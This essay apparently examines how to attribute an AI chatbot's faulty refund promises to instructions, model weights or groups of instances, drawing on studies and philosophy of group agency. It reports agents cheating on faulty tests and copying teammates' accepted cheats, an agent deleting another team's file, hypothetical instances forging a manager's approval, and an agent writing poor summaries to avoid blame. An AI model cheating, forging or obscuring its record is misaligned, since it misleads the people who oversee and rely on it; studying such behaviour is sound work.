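The 200 promises amount to 2% of the night's conversations. If they were spread evenly across the instances, they would suggest a mild tendency in the model. But suppose the retailer had given 1,000 of the instances a new instruction sheet, and those instances made 190 of the promises, a rate of 19%. The other 9,000 made 10, a rate of 0.11%. At the lower rate, 1,000 instances would have made about one promise, which suggests that the retailer's sheet caused most of the 190.

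The cause could also be something that accompanied the new sheet. If the retailer tried the sheet on its complaints line first, those 1,000 instances had angrier customers. The retailer could settle this by rerunning their conversations with the old sheet or by giving the new sheet to instances chosen at random.

Even a perfect experiment of that kind would not rule out a fault in the model, because all 10,000 instances had the same weights. The sheet may be clear enough, and this model may misread it. To separate the two causes, the retailer has to give a different model the same instructions and conversations. The retailer should also give the second model the old sheet, in case that model makes forbidden promises whatever the instructions are.

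| Second model, old sheet | Second model, new sheet | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19% | The sheet misleads models generally |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | Ava's model handles this sheet badly |
| 0.1% | 5% | The sheet is misleading, and Ava's model is unusually easy to mislead |

In the last case, the 190 promises do not divide neatly between the two causes. Keeping the old sheet would have prevented about 189 of them. Using the second model would have prevented about 140, since 5% of 1,000 is 50. These figures add up to about 329, more than the 190 promises made, because most of the promises needed both the new sheet and the first model.

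The experiment also doesn't show how well a model should handle bad instructions. If the sheet allowed every customer $300, the instances followed their instructions, and a model that refused would have been faulty. If the instruction was only to "make things right", a good model would have checked the policy first. Calling something a model-level fault therefore requires a standard for what the model should handle, as well as a rate. Liability law determines whether failing to meet that standard is a design defect.

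If the retailer had tried 20 typical conversations, it would have had a 98.5% chance (1 − 0.81²⁰) of seeing at least one forbidden promise, given the 19% rate. A fault that appears in 0.11% of conversations is much harder to find, since even a trial of 1,000 conversations would miss it about a third of the time.

### Errors that different models share

The test with a second model works best if the two models fail independently, but often they don't. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with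 13% for random picks.

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. The same was true of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

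Later work on other tasks has found similar patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. The best single model was right on 90.5% of questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors.

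When models give the same wrong answer, the cause may lie outside the models. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people who had never met would also agree on them more than a third of the time. Similar training data or mistakes in the answer key could have the same effect. These studies measure how often models fail together, but they don't isolate the cause.

For the retailer, the first row of the table therefore has two possible explanations. If another company's model also makes the promise 19% of the time, the sheet may be misleading, or the two models may share a weakness, such as giving in to unhappy customers. A model with a different developer and architecture is less likely to share the weakness, but it still might. The retailer could also show the sheet and some of the conversations to 20 experienced refund clerks. If most of them would have promised the $300,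 the sheet is misleading, but if none would have, the fact that the second model made the same promise does little to excuse the first.

Correlated errors also make it less reliable to ask several models whether each promise broke the policy. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges provided as much information as 2.18 independent judges would. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, far more often than independent judges would have been.

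### The same weights in different contexts

Experiments on cheating show how far a model's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests for their code was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade them to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

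OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted also made a large difference. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for agents working without it in teams whose record was still empty.

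The same weights might seem like a cheat to someone who saw only the 94% and mostly honest to someone who saw only the 7%. The context alone doesn't explain the cheating, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when shown a teammate's accepted cheat. This resembles the second row of the table, because the record led one model to cheat but not the other.

It is less clear what the cheating expresses. The agents may have taken the "accepted" label as permission, which would suggest that they were deferring to what they thought was the real rule rather than being indifferent to rules. In support of this, the rate at which agents copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that auditors had later overturned the approval. But 68% is still high, and Vaid suggests that the record also gave agents a method, since it showed them code that passed.

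Vaid also tested whether the tendency outlasted the problem that set it off. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then received a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new instance took over with only the previous one's notes, 39% cheated. Most of the change was therefore in the context and disappeared with the conversation. If Ava's instances pick up bad habits this way, starting new ones would help more than retraining the model.

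Stricter instructions can affect models differently. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% with the ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. However, four models cheated more with the warnings. Each model has only one recorded attempt at each task under each set of instructions (1,518 in total), so chance could explain some of those four increases, but the overall fall is much too large to be chance.

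A persona can change behaviour too. The name "Ava" probably adds only a light role, but a deeper change of character, as in the Voldemort example, can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. The retailer should rerun whole conversations, since a long exchange may have moved the model away from its usual character before the customer asked for money. If the fault is in the Assistant itself, the developer cannot excuse it by blaming the persona, because the developer's training shaped the Assistant's character.

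### Ten thousand runs that count as 244

Suppose the retailer tries to settle the matter by testing the model 10,000 times, with 400 runs of each of 25 refund scenarios. The results will look more precise than they are, because runs of the same scenario tend to come out alike, so each new run of a scenario adds less information than the last.

Statisticians measure this likeness with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ, the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between scenarios. It is 0 if the scenario makes no difference and 1 if every run of a scenario gives the same result. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula that Kish developed for surveys in 1965. With m runs of each scenario, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than for independent runs by a factor called the *design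 effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the total number of runs, n, by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would carry the same information:

effective number of runs = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 399 × 0.1 = 40.9, so the 10,000 runs are equivalent to 10,000/40.9, or about 244, independent runs. For an estimated rate of 2%, the usual margin of error grows from about 0.3 percentage points to about 1.8. More runs of the same scenarios would hardly help. Even a million would be equivalent to just under 250 independent runs, because the effective number cannot exceed the number of scenarios divided by ρ. Spreading the original 10,000 runs over 250 scenarios, with 40 runs of each, would raise the effective number to about 2,040.

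The correlation can be much higher than 0.1. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had 15 small and medium-sized models estimate quantities for 529 questions, with about 350 answers per model to each question. The errors in two answers by the same model had a correlation of 0.906 across questions. By the formula, 30 answers from one model are equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1 independent answers. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.591, so 30 answers count as about 1.65 independent answers.

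The instances in that experiment went wrong together because the model had a typical error on each question that every instance shared. Apart from this shared error, their errors on any one question were practically uncorrelated, and the instances were not influencing one another. Repeated runs in one situation are therefore poor evidence of what a model does in general, though they are good evidence of what it does in that situation. The 1,000 conversations with the new sheet give the retailer a good estimate of what Ava's model does with that sheet. But the retailer has tried only two sheets, so it has a sample of two for judging how the model handles refund instructions.

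Communication between instances makes the problem worse. Vaid found that in networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If Ava's instances can read a log of earlier refunds, one unlucky promise early in the evening could have led to many of the later ones. The 200 promises would then be closer to one accident than to 200 separate signs of a bad model, and the shared log would be the first thing to fix.

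### What a cheating rate attributes to a model

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models, ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one of them, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

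Very different patterns can produce the same average. Suppose a model is run equally often in 25 scenarios and cheats in 0.8% of the runs. It might cheat in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the others, in which case an engineer should look for what is special about that scenario. Or it might cheat in one of every 125 runs of each scenario, in which case it has a weak tendency that could show up anywhere.

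Comparing the models is more informative than any single rate, because it repeats the retailer's second-model test on a larger scale. The models faced the same scenarios, so the scenarios alone cannot explain why one cheated in 0.8% of runs and another in 62.8%. Clustering cannot explain a gap that large either. In the worst case, where each scenario counts as a single observation, the margin of error on the 62.8% would be about 19 percentage points. Smaller gaps are less certain. On the same assumption, the 8.0% rate for Google's Gemini 4 Neon has a margin of more than 10 points, so 25 scenarios might not be enough to distinguish it from the model with the 0.8% rate.

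Rates of this kind depend on more than the model's weights. Kaur points out that a measured rate of harm also depends on how the testers prompt the model, what they count as harm, which threats they have in mind and how they sample, so changing any of these changes the rate even when the model stays the same. The rate also depends on how many cases the testers detect. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute used a language model to look for cheating in records of other models' work. Because this monitor can miss cases, the institute treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

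Even the ranking of models can depend on the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Part of that difference may come from skill, since a model that cannot get a cheat to work will look honest.

Kaur sets three conditions for drawing conclusions about deployment from a test: enough data, test cases that represent real use, and results that reflect a general property of the model rather than practice on the test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which helps with the third. Whether the scenarios represent real use depends on how a company uses its agents. A company that uses agents to manage servers can learn more from the scenarios than a retailer that uses agents to answer complaints.

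In a news article, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) presents the results as a warning about higher-stakes settings. That may be right, but a cheating rate on ordinary tasks does not establish it. A model that is careless with a storage cache could still be careful with a patient's medication, so someone would have to test both.

### How people judge all AIs by one

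Most of Ava's customers will hear about the refunds and, without running any experiments, form a view of Ava or perhaps of all chatbots. Psychologists call the spread of a moral judgement from one individual to a group *moral spillover*. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested for it in two preregistered experiments with American participants recruited online.

In the first experiment, 720 people read about a human or chatbot assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and the software disrupted colleagues' work. In the other, the assistant installed ordinary software and nothing happened. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant, and assistants of its kind in general, were to act immorally.

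The bad act raised the rating of chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93, and of human assistants in general from 2.67 to 3.49. The act explained about 13% of the variation in these group ratings (partial eta squared of 0.13). The increase looked larger for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The AI's bad act raised the rating of AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, while the human's bad act barely changed the rating of humans (4.15 compared with 4.05). This is the double standard in the paper's title. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant but small (partial eta squared = 0.04).

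"Double standard" may be too strong. After reading about the malicious AI, participants still thought AIs less likely than humans to act immorally. They changed their minds more about AIs than about humans, which can be reasonable. Someone who has known hundreds of people but knows little about AI will learn more about AIs from one bad case than about humans from one more bad employee. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people lack settled expectations of AI and see AIs as more alike than humans are, but their experiments did not test these explanations.

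Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested the idea that people see AIs as all alike. They ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about government services. In one, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly care was cut from 56 hours to 32 because of a miscalculation. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistake, and then rated how likely an algorithm doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes. The other half read that a person had made it, and rated a person doing that job. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

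The difference was 0.36 standard deviations, and about the same in a nationally representative sample of 300 (0.35) and among 202 people with a background in technology (0.34). Across the main studies that compared an algorithm with a person, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.65. The difference could partly reflect a belief that algorithms make more mistakes, but it was still 0.55 in a study of 502 people in which Longoni and colleagues told everyone that 35% to 40% of such calculations were wrong. Participants also rated algorithms as much more similar to one another than people, and this perception statistically accounted for most of the effect. Knowing more about AI made no difference.

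In a further study of 403 people, some participants read that states used different contractors and that their algorithms had little in common. Their ratings were 4.64 for the algorithm and 4.45 for the person, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among participants who did not read this, the ratings were 5.28 and 4.39. The effect also disappeared when a person would make the final decision in the second state. Many people seem to generalise because they assume that the systems are alike, and to stop when told otherwise.

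The kind of mistake may also affect how much people infer from it. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) argues that people treat an AI's failure at something humans find easy as highly informative about its overall performance. Reading a refund policy is easy for people, so customers may conclude from Ava's promises that it is bad at everything. How hard a task is for humans doesn't predict how well a model will do it reliably enough to justify that conclusion.

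### When copies are good evidence about each other

Longoni and colleagues regard the inference from Arkansas to Kentucky as an overgeneralisation, because government agencies buy or build their systems separately. The inference would have been good if both states had rented the same model and given it the same instructions. Two instances with the same weights and the same text have practically the same probability of giving any particular reply. No two people are that alike, so in this case one instance's conduct is better evidence about another's than a clerk's could be about a colleague's.

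One copy's failure is weaker evidence about other copies the more their contexts differ. If a failure recurs across unrelated customers, instructions and companies, and stops when somebody changes the model, it is good evidence about every copy. But when a failure required one customer's elaborate trick, it shows that other copies would be vulnerable to the same trick, not that they would fail in the same way with an ordinary customer.

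Good conduct by some instances is no easier to generalise from than bad conduct. The 9,000 instances with the old sheet made only 10 forbidden promises, and nothing in that record suggested that the same weights would do worse with the new one. Models from the same developer are also not copies of one another, and their conduct can differ widely. On Gray Swan's test, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, both far below the 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

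Predicting that another instance would do the same is also different from blaming it. A customer who has heard about the refunds can reasonably ask a member of staff to confirm whatever Ava offers her. But she has no reason to hold the instance she is talking to responsible for promises that other instances made, even if it would have made them too.

How far her distrust should extend depends on the cause. If the weights were at fault, she should be wary of the same model at other companies, even under another name. If the instruction sheet was at fault and would mislead most models, she can trust the model elsewhere, but she should stay wary of this retailer as long as it keeps the sheet, even after it replaces Ava's model with another.

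## When many instances count as one collective agent

Two instances with the same weights can be good evidence about each other without ever doing anything together. Whether they also form a group that acts depends on what passes between them. The retailer could run Ava's instances in three ways:

- Separate copies: each instance serves its own customer, and nothing one instance learns reaches another.
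- A directed team: one instance, the *orchestrator*, divides a job among subagents and combines their results.
- An undirected team: no instance is in charge, but all of them read and write a shared log and adjust their work to what they find there.

### What makes a group an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups, such as companies, courts and states, are agents over and above their members. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, says that any agent, human or not, must have states that represent how things are, states that work as goals, and a capacity to pursue those goals in light of what it represents. A group also needs a procedure that turns its members' views into decisions. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, points out that knowing everything the members believe and desire is not enough to explain what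 a group does, because its actions also depend on whether it decides by dictatorship, majority or some other rule.

Separate copies do not meet these conditions. They do not pool information, and no instance decides for the others. They resemble the pedestrians in one of List's examples, whose unlucky movements cause a stampede although the crowd never decides to do anything. The retailer is a group agent, however, and the instances work for it much as clerks would, so a harm the copies cause may still be the retailer's act.

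A team of subagents directed by an orchestrator has a better claim to be a collective agent. The orchestrator's context describes the whole job, its instructions supply a goal, and the subagents carry out the plan. But if the orchestrator makes every decision, it is simplest to describe the orchestrator as the agent and the subagents as its tools. List believes in group agents because social scientists cannot explain the behaviour of firms and states without them. If a team always does what its orchestrator decides, we can explain its behaviour without a further agent.

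*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a behavioural test for undirected teams, much like the one Arbel and colleagues use for thick identity. Under this test, a group that predictably acts as if it were pursuing a goal can be one agent even if its members do not share that goal. The group also needs no leader, as an improvising jazz ensemble shows. One of the paper's examples is the actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning. The critic aims only to predict accurately how much reward each action will earn, and the actor aims only to choose actions with high predictions, yet the pair behaves like one agent seeking reward. Similarly, one instance of Ava might only forecast customers' ratings of offers, while another writes offers to get high forecasts. Together they could end up buying good ratings with the retailer's money,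 although neither had that aim.

Almost anything counts as an agent if we can credit it with any goal we like, so Jørgensen and colleagues also look for behaviour that changes with the circumstances. The retailer could check for this by stopping half the instances mid-shift. Separate copies would carry on as before, but if the remaining instances find the abandoned cases in the log and take over the urgent ones, then describing the team as one agent trying to clear the queue is informative.

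A team can pass a test of this kind without being blameworthy. List allows that even a thermostat meets the three basic conditions, and *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (Altehenger and Menges, 2024) observes that toddlers and many animals do too. List requires a responsible agent to have control, reasonable access to information, and the ability to judge what is right and be guided by that judgement. Companies can build in this ability through ethics committees and compliance departments. A team of instances might have a subagent that reviews plans and can veto them, but the subagent would have to respond to moral reasons and not just to a list of forbidden words.

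### A decision that most members reject

Suppose the retailer allows a late refund only if the item arrived faulty and the customer reported the fault within 30 days. Three instances vote on a $300 claim after reading different evidence: the customer's messages, the photographs and the call records.

| | Faulty on arrival? | Reported in time? | Refund owed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
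| Instance 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Instance 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every instance reasons correctly from its own answers, but the majority's answers contradict one another. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. If the software counts only the votes in the last column, the retailer refuses the claim. If it takes the majority answer on each premise and derives the conclusion from those answers, the retailer pays the claim, although two of the three instances voted to refuse it.

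With more premises, a group can reach a decision that all of its members reject. In List's example, a court will find a defendant liable for breach of contract only if he did the act, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each of the three judges thinks that two of these conditions are met and one is not, and each rejects a different condition. Every condition therefore has a two-to-one majority, so a court that votes on the premises finds him liable, although every judge thinks he is not. No voting rule avoids the problem completely. A group that wants consistent answers to connected questions must sometimes go against the majority on one of them.

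If each instance independently answers yes to each premise 90% of the time, the pattern in the table occurs in 6 × 0.81 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about 3.9%, of claims. (One instance accepts both premises, one rejects only the first and one rejects only the second, and there are six ways to assign these answers to the three instances.) At that rate, a company that handles 10,000 claims would see the pattern about 390 times. The true rate would probably be lower, since instances of one model tend to make the same mistakes and so disagree less often.

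List concludes that responsibility for a group's decision does not always divide among its members. This seems right for the three instances. It would be odd to blame instance 2 for a payment it voted against, and instance 1 could not have secured the payment alone. But the team's "view" comes from a few lines of vote-counting code, and List also holds people responsible for a group's conduct if they knowingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation behind it. The programmer who chose to count votes on each premise is a designer in this sense, and could have foreseen that the rule would sometimes overrule most of the instances.

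### Companies as a model for teams of instances

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that group agents such as companies are a kind of AI whose hardware is social instead of electronic, because a company takes in information from many sources, combines it and acts on the result. One important difference is that people constitute a company, in the sense that its decisions consist of what they do under its rules, whereas people usually only cause an AI system to exist and run.

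A team of instances combines the two relations, since it is made up of instances, and people design and start it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a possible extreme in which whole companies consist of AI agents and have beliefs and goals that differ from those of the individual agents.

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reject the comparison between companies and AI systems because a company consists of agents and acts through them, while an AI system does not. Their objection is weaker when applied to a team of instances, if each instance is an agent. But a company may be able to respond to moral criticism only because the people in it can, and a team of instances has no people in it to provide that capacity. List replies that some other mechanism could provide it, but does not claim that existing AI systems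 have one.

### Shared intention and identical dispositions

People can act together without forming a group agent. Two neighbours who carry a sofa downstairs act jointly, but nobody needs to suppose that the pair has a mind of its own. The philosopher Michael Bratman explains such cases by how the participants' intentions fit together. *Acting with AI* (2026) takes several conditions from his work, including that each participant intends that they do the thing together, plans to do it by way of the other's part, and stays committed as long as the other does. All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that each participant knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

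None of this requires a formal organisation. According to *Evolutionarily Primitive Social Entities* (2026), the chimpanzees that hunt in groups in Ivory Coast's Taï forest meet Bratman's requirements. An undirected team of instances might therefore meet them too if its members used the log to fit their plans together.

Separate copies share only their dispositions. Commuters who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain act alike and for the same reason, but none of them intends anything about the others. Similarly, an instance of Ava cannot plan its part around other instances if it does not know they are running.

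If an instance did know about its copies, identical dispositions could replace some communication. Ten instances that had to choose the same password without exchanging messages would probably do better than ten strangers, because each could expect the others to find the same option obvious. But many joint tasks require participants to do different things, which being identical makes harder.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied a task of this second kind. Each agent in a group proposes a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, do not know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If ten agents always choose the same number, their total is always a multiple of ten, so they can never reach a target of 243. They also tend to overshoot, because they all lower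 their guesses together and then raise them together.

In 7,150 runs with groups of GPT-4.1 agents, each additional member reduced the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the randomness of the agents' sampling from the lowest to the highest setting tested increased the odds by about 50%, presumably because it made the copies less alike. Riedl then gave different personas to the agents in groups of ten, and told some of these groups to think about what the other agents might do. Only the groups with both personas and this instruction developed stable, complementary roles directed at the shared goal. Riedl measured coordination partly by testing whether three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error better than the guesses of the best pair among them.

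The experiment is good evidence that sharing weights is not enough for joint action, although it used older models and a simple game, and complementary guesses do not prove that the agents intended anything together. It also suggests that a deployer can make a collection of copies more like a team by changing a few sentences in their instructions, and a deployer who does this shares responsibility for what the team then does.

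Petersson's condition for collective action is weaker than Bratman's. Each member must see itself as part of a unit that acts, and seeing itself this way must help to explain its behaviour. Petersson uses the condition to separate members of a responsible group from bystanders, and warns that a shared trait such as nationality is not enough to make someone a member. Shared weights are not enough either, because grouping instances by their weights would place the 9,800 that kept to the refund policy in the same responsible group as the 200 that broke it.

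### Failing to become a group

Even people who have never formed a group may share responsibility for not forming one. The philosopher Virginia Held argued this in 1970 using the case of strangers in a subway car who watch one passenger strangle another. Together they could stop him, but none of them could do it alone. According to Held, as quoted in Doan's *Collective Inaction and Collective Epistemic Agency*, such a "random collection" can be blamed only if the necessary action is "obvious to the reasonable person" and its expected outcome is clearly favourable. If it is obvious that something must be done but not what, the strangers may instead be responsible for failing to form a group that can decide.

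Suppose the retailer's payment tool starts paying every refund twice, and the scaffold freezes all payments when any two instances raise an alarm. Fifty instances notice the fault, but none raises an alarm. If each knew the rule and knew that others had noticed, Held's argument applies to them almost as it does to the passengers, provided that instances can be responsible for anything. If each thought it was the only one to notice, it had reason to believe its alarm would achieve nothing.

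Schmid, in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, similarly holds that strangers can be to blame if they have practical knowledge of what they should be doing together, even if they are not organised. Petersson reports Stanley Bates's objection that the people in Held's examples can talk to one another about what to do, so they already have an informal way of deciding. Separate copies of Ava have no such way of deciding and cannot create one, because the scaffold determines whether messages can pass between them.

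The duty to organise therefore falls mainly on the retailer, which could have given the instances a shared alarm. Doan objects that Held's condition excuses people whenever a problem has no obvious solution, as with climate change, which is when they most need to organise. The retailer's managers could try the same excuse if they had noticed odd payments but did not know the cause. Held's second duty answers much of this objection, because even without knowing the remedy, the managers could see that somebody had to be able to look for one.

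### Liability for a partner's acts

Criminal law can hold one member of a group responsible for another's crimes. In *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), Daniel Pinkerton had conspired with his brother Walter to evade liquor tax. The Supreme Court upheld Daniel's conviction for tax offences that Walter had committed, some of them while Daniel was in prison. It held that a conspirator is guilty of a partner's crimes if those crimes further the conspiracy, fall within its scope and are a foreseeable result of the agreement. Arbel and colleagues list conspiracy law among the tools that courts already use to connect acts with the people behind them.

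The rule is meant for criminal defendants, so it applies to AI instances only by analogy. The analogy fits best when instances make a plan together. If five instances agree through the log to win back a lost customer "by any means", and one of them forges a receipt, it seems reasonable to attribute the forgery to all five, because the other four accepted a plan that made forgery likely.

The analogy fails for separate copies because they have agreed to nothing. When people act alike, it can be evidence of a conspiracy because they would probably have acted differently without one, but copies act alike without any plan. The analogy is also weaker for a directed team, since Daniel could have refused to join his brother's scheme, whereas a subagent starts with its assignment already in its context.

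Foreseeability would also limit liability less among copies than it does among people. Daniel could say that he never expected his brother to go so far. An instance that would forge a receipt in a given situation has good reason to expect a copy to do the same, at least if it can predict its own behaviour. If having reason to expect an act were enough for liability, each member of a team of copies would answer for nearly everything the others did in pursuit of the plan.

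### Adding up what the instances knew

A group can also have all the information it needs to prevent a harm even when each member has only a fragment. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank did not file the reports the law required for cash withdrawals over $10,000. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this *collective knowledge* instruction.

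Suppose the retailer sells an electric heater. A customer tells one instance of Ava that the plug has turned brown. Another instance is told that the heater stays on past its set temperature. A third, which handles suppliers' messages, reads that the manufacturer began using a cheaper safety switch in March. Each instance gives a sensible reply and closes its case. The retailer keeps selling the heater, and one unit sets fire to a kitchen.

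No instance knew that the heater was dangerous, and no single instance made the decisive error. Under the reasoning in the bank case, the retailer knew all three facts and should have stopped selling the heater. This result is attractive because the retailer chose to divide the work in a way that kept the facts apart.

The doctrine was made for employees, though, and it fits instances less well. An employee who hears about a brown plug may remember it a week later when a colleague mentions the switch. Instances share weights but not what they read in their conversations, so once a conversation ends, the fact exists only in a log, if the retailer keeps one. And if three retailers run the same model and each receives one of the three messages, none of them has all the facts, and the developer may have no right to read their customers' conversations.

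If a company counts as knowing everything in its instances' contexts, it knows far more than anyone could have put together beforehand. There are about 167 billion ways to choose three conversations from 10,000, though after a fire it is easy to find the three that should have caused alarm. List's condition of reasonable access to information is a fairer standard, under which the retailer should answer for what a sensible search of its logs would have revealed. That may be a lot, since a model can compare thousands of complaints overnight, which the bank's managers could not have done in the 1980s.

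Combining facts is also different from combining intentions. In the bank case, the prosecution still had to prove that the bank broke the law wilfully, and the appeals court pointed to evidence of the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another appeals court refused to let a jury combine employees' innocent pieces of knowledge to show that a company had knowingly made false claims to the government. Likewise, three innocent instances can together give a retailer enough information to act on without giving it any intention to cause a kitchen fire.

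### The collective as a scapegoat

A company that has lost money or hurt somebody could try to avoid blame by saying that a collective of AI agents was responsible. It could claim that the collective developed its own aims, that no employee approved them, and that the collective has since shut down. List warns against letting companies delegate risky decisions to AI systems and then excuse themselves by saying "the algorithm did it".

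Refusing to blame groups can also leave a gap in responsibility. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and nearly 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. In List's view, treating the company itself as responsible could have closed that gap.

Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, answers the scapegoat objection by arguing that the law can hold both an AI system and the people or companies behind it responsible. The law already does something similar with employees. Arbel and colleagues note that an employee remains liable for her own wrongs even if her employer is also liable for them. Bhargava and Velasquez add that people who set up an organisation to do wrong are responsible for doing so,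 whatever anyone decides about the organisation.

They also reject the idea that every bad outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility to divide. They mean this as a criticism of List and Pettit, but it also strengthens the reply to the scapegoat objection. If there is no fixed amount, blaming the team for the forged receipt does not reduce the responsibility of the manager who told it to use any means. What the manager did, knew and could have prevented is the same whether or not the team also counts as an agent.

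The reply can still fail in practice if investigators stop after naming the collective. List would therefore allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to bear responsibility or somebody else formally takes it on. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that demanding moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. For a team of instances, it is much easier to have somebody else take responsibility, since the retailer can name a person to answer for the team before it starts work.

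Unlike blame, a financial loss is a fixed amount. If a court divided the $60,000 loss from Ava's refunds equally between the retailer and a team of instances with no assets, $30,000 would go unpaid. A court can name a collective among those at fault without harming anyone's claim, but it should not reduce what the others owe unless the collective can pay its share.

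## Blame and punishment when agents can be copied or deleted

By the time anyone finds out what an instance did, it may have stopped running while copies of it carry on elsewhere. Suppose that instance 4871 of Ava, halfway through a long conversation, forges a manager's approval for a $300 refund. The retailer discovers the forgery the next day. Instance 4871 has ended, but three close relatives of it are running:

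- The *earlier copy* continues from a version of the conversation that the scaffold saved ten minutes before the forgery.
- The *later copy* continues from a version saved ten minutes after the forgery, so the forgery is in its context.
- The *fresh instance* has the same weights and instructions but is serving a new customer.

Anyone who thinks AI systems cannot deserve blame will not blame any of the three. But if instance 4871 did deserve blame, at least in the modest sense of a negative judgement on what its conduct expressed, the retailer may wonder whether any of that blame passes to the others.

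### Whether blame passes to a copy

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke held that a person's accountability for a past act depends on whether his consciousness reaches back to it, which most readers take to mean whether he remembers doing it. Locke imagined two consciousnesses that take turns in one body, one by day and one by night, with no shared memories. He thought they would be two persons and that neither should answer for what the other did. Instance 4871 and the fresh instance are much like the day and night persons, with the weights in place of the body. By Locke's test, only the later copy is accountable for the forgery.

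This test is unreliable because anyone can edit an instance's memory. Deleting the page that records the forgery from the later copy's context would clear that copy of blame. Adding a false page that shows an innocent instance forging an approval would make that instance "remember" a wrong that nobody committed. Scaffolds also summarise long conversations, and if a summary omitted a forgery, the test would no longer attribute it to the agent. This would give a dishonest agent a reason to write poor summaries.

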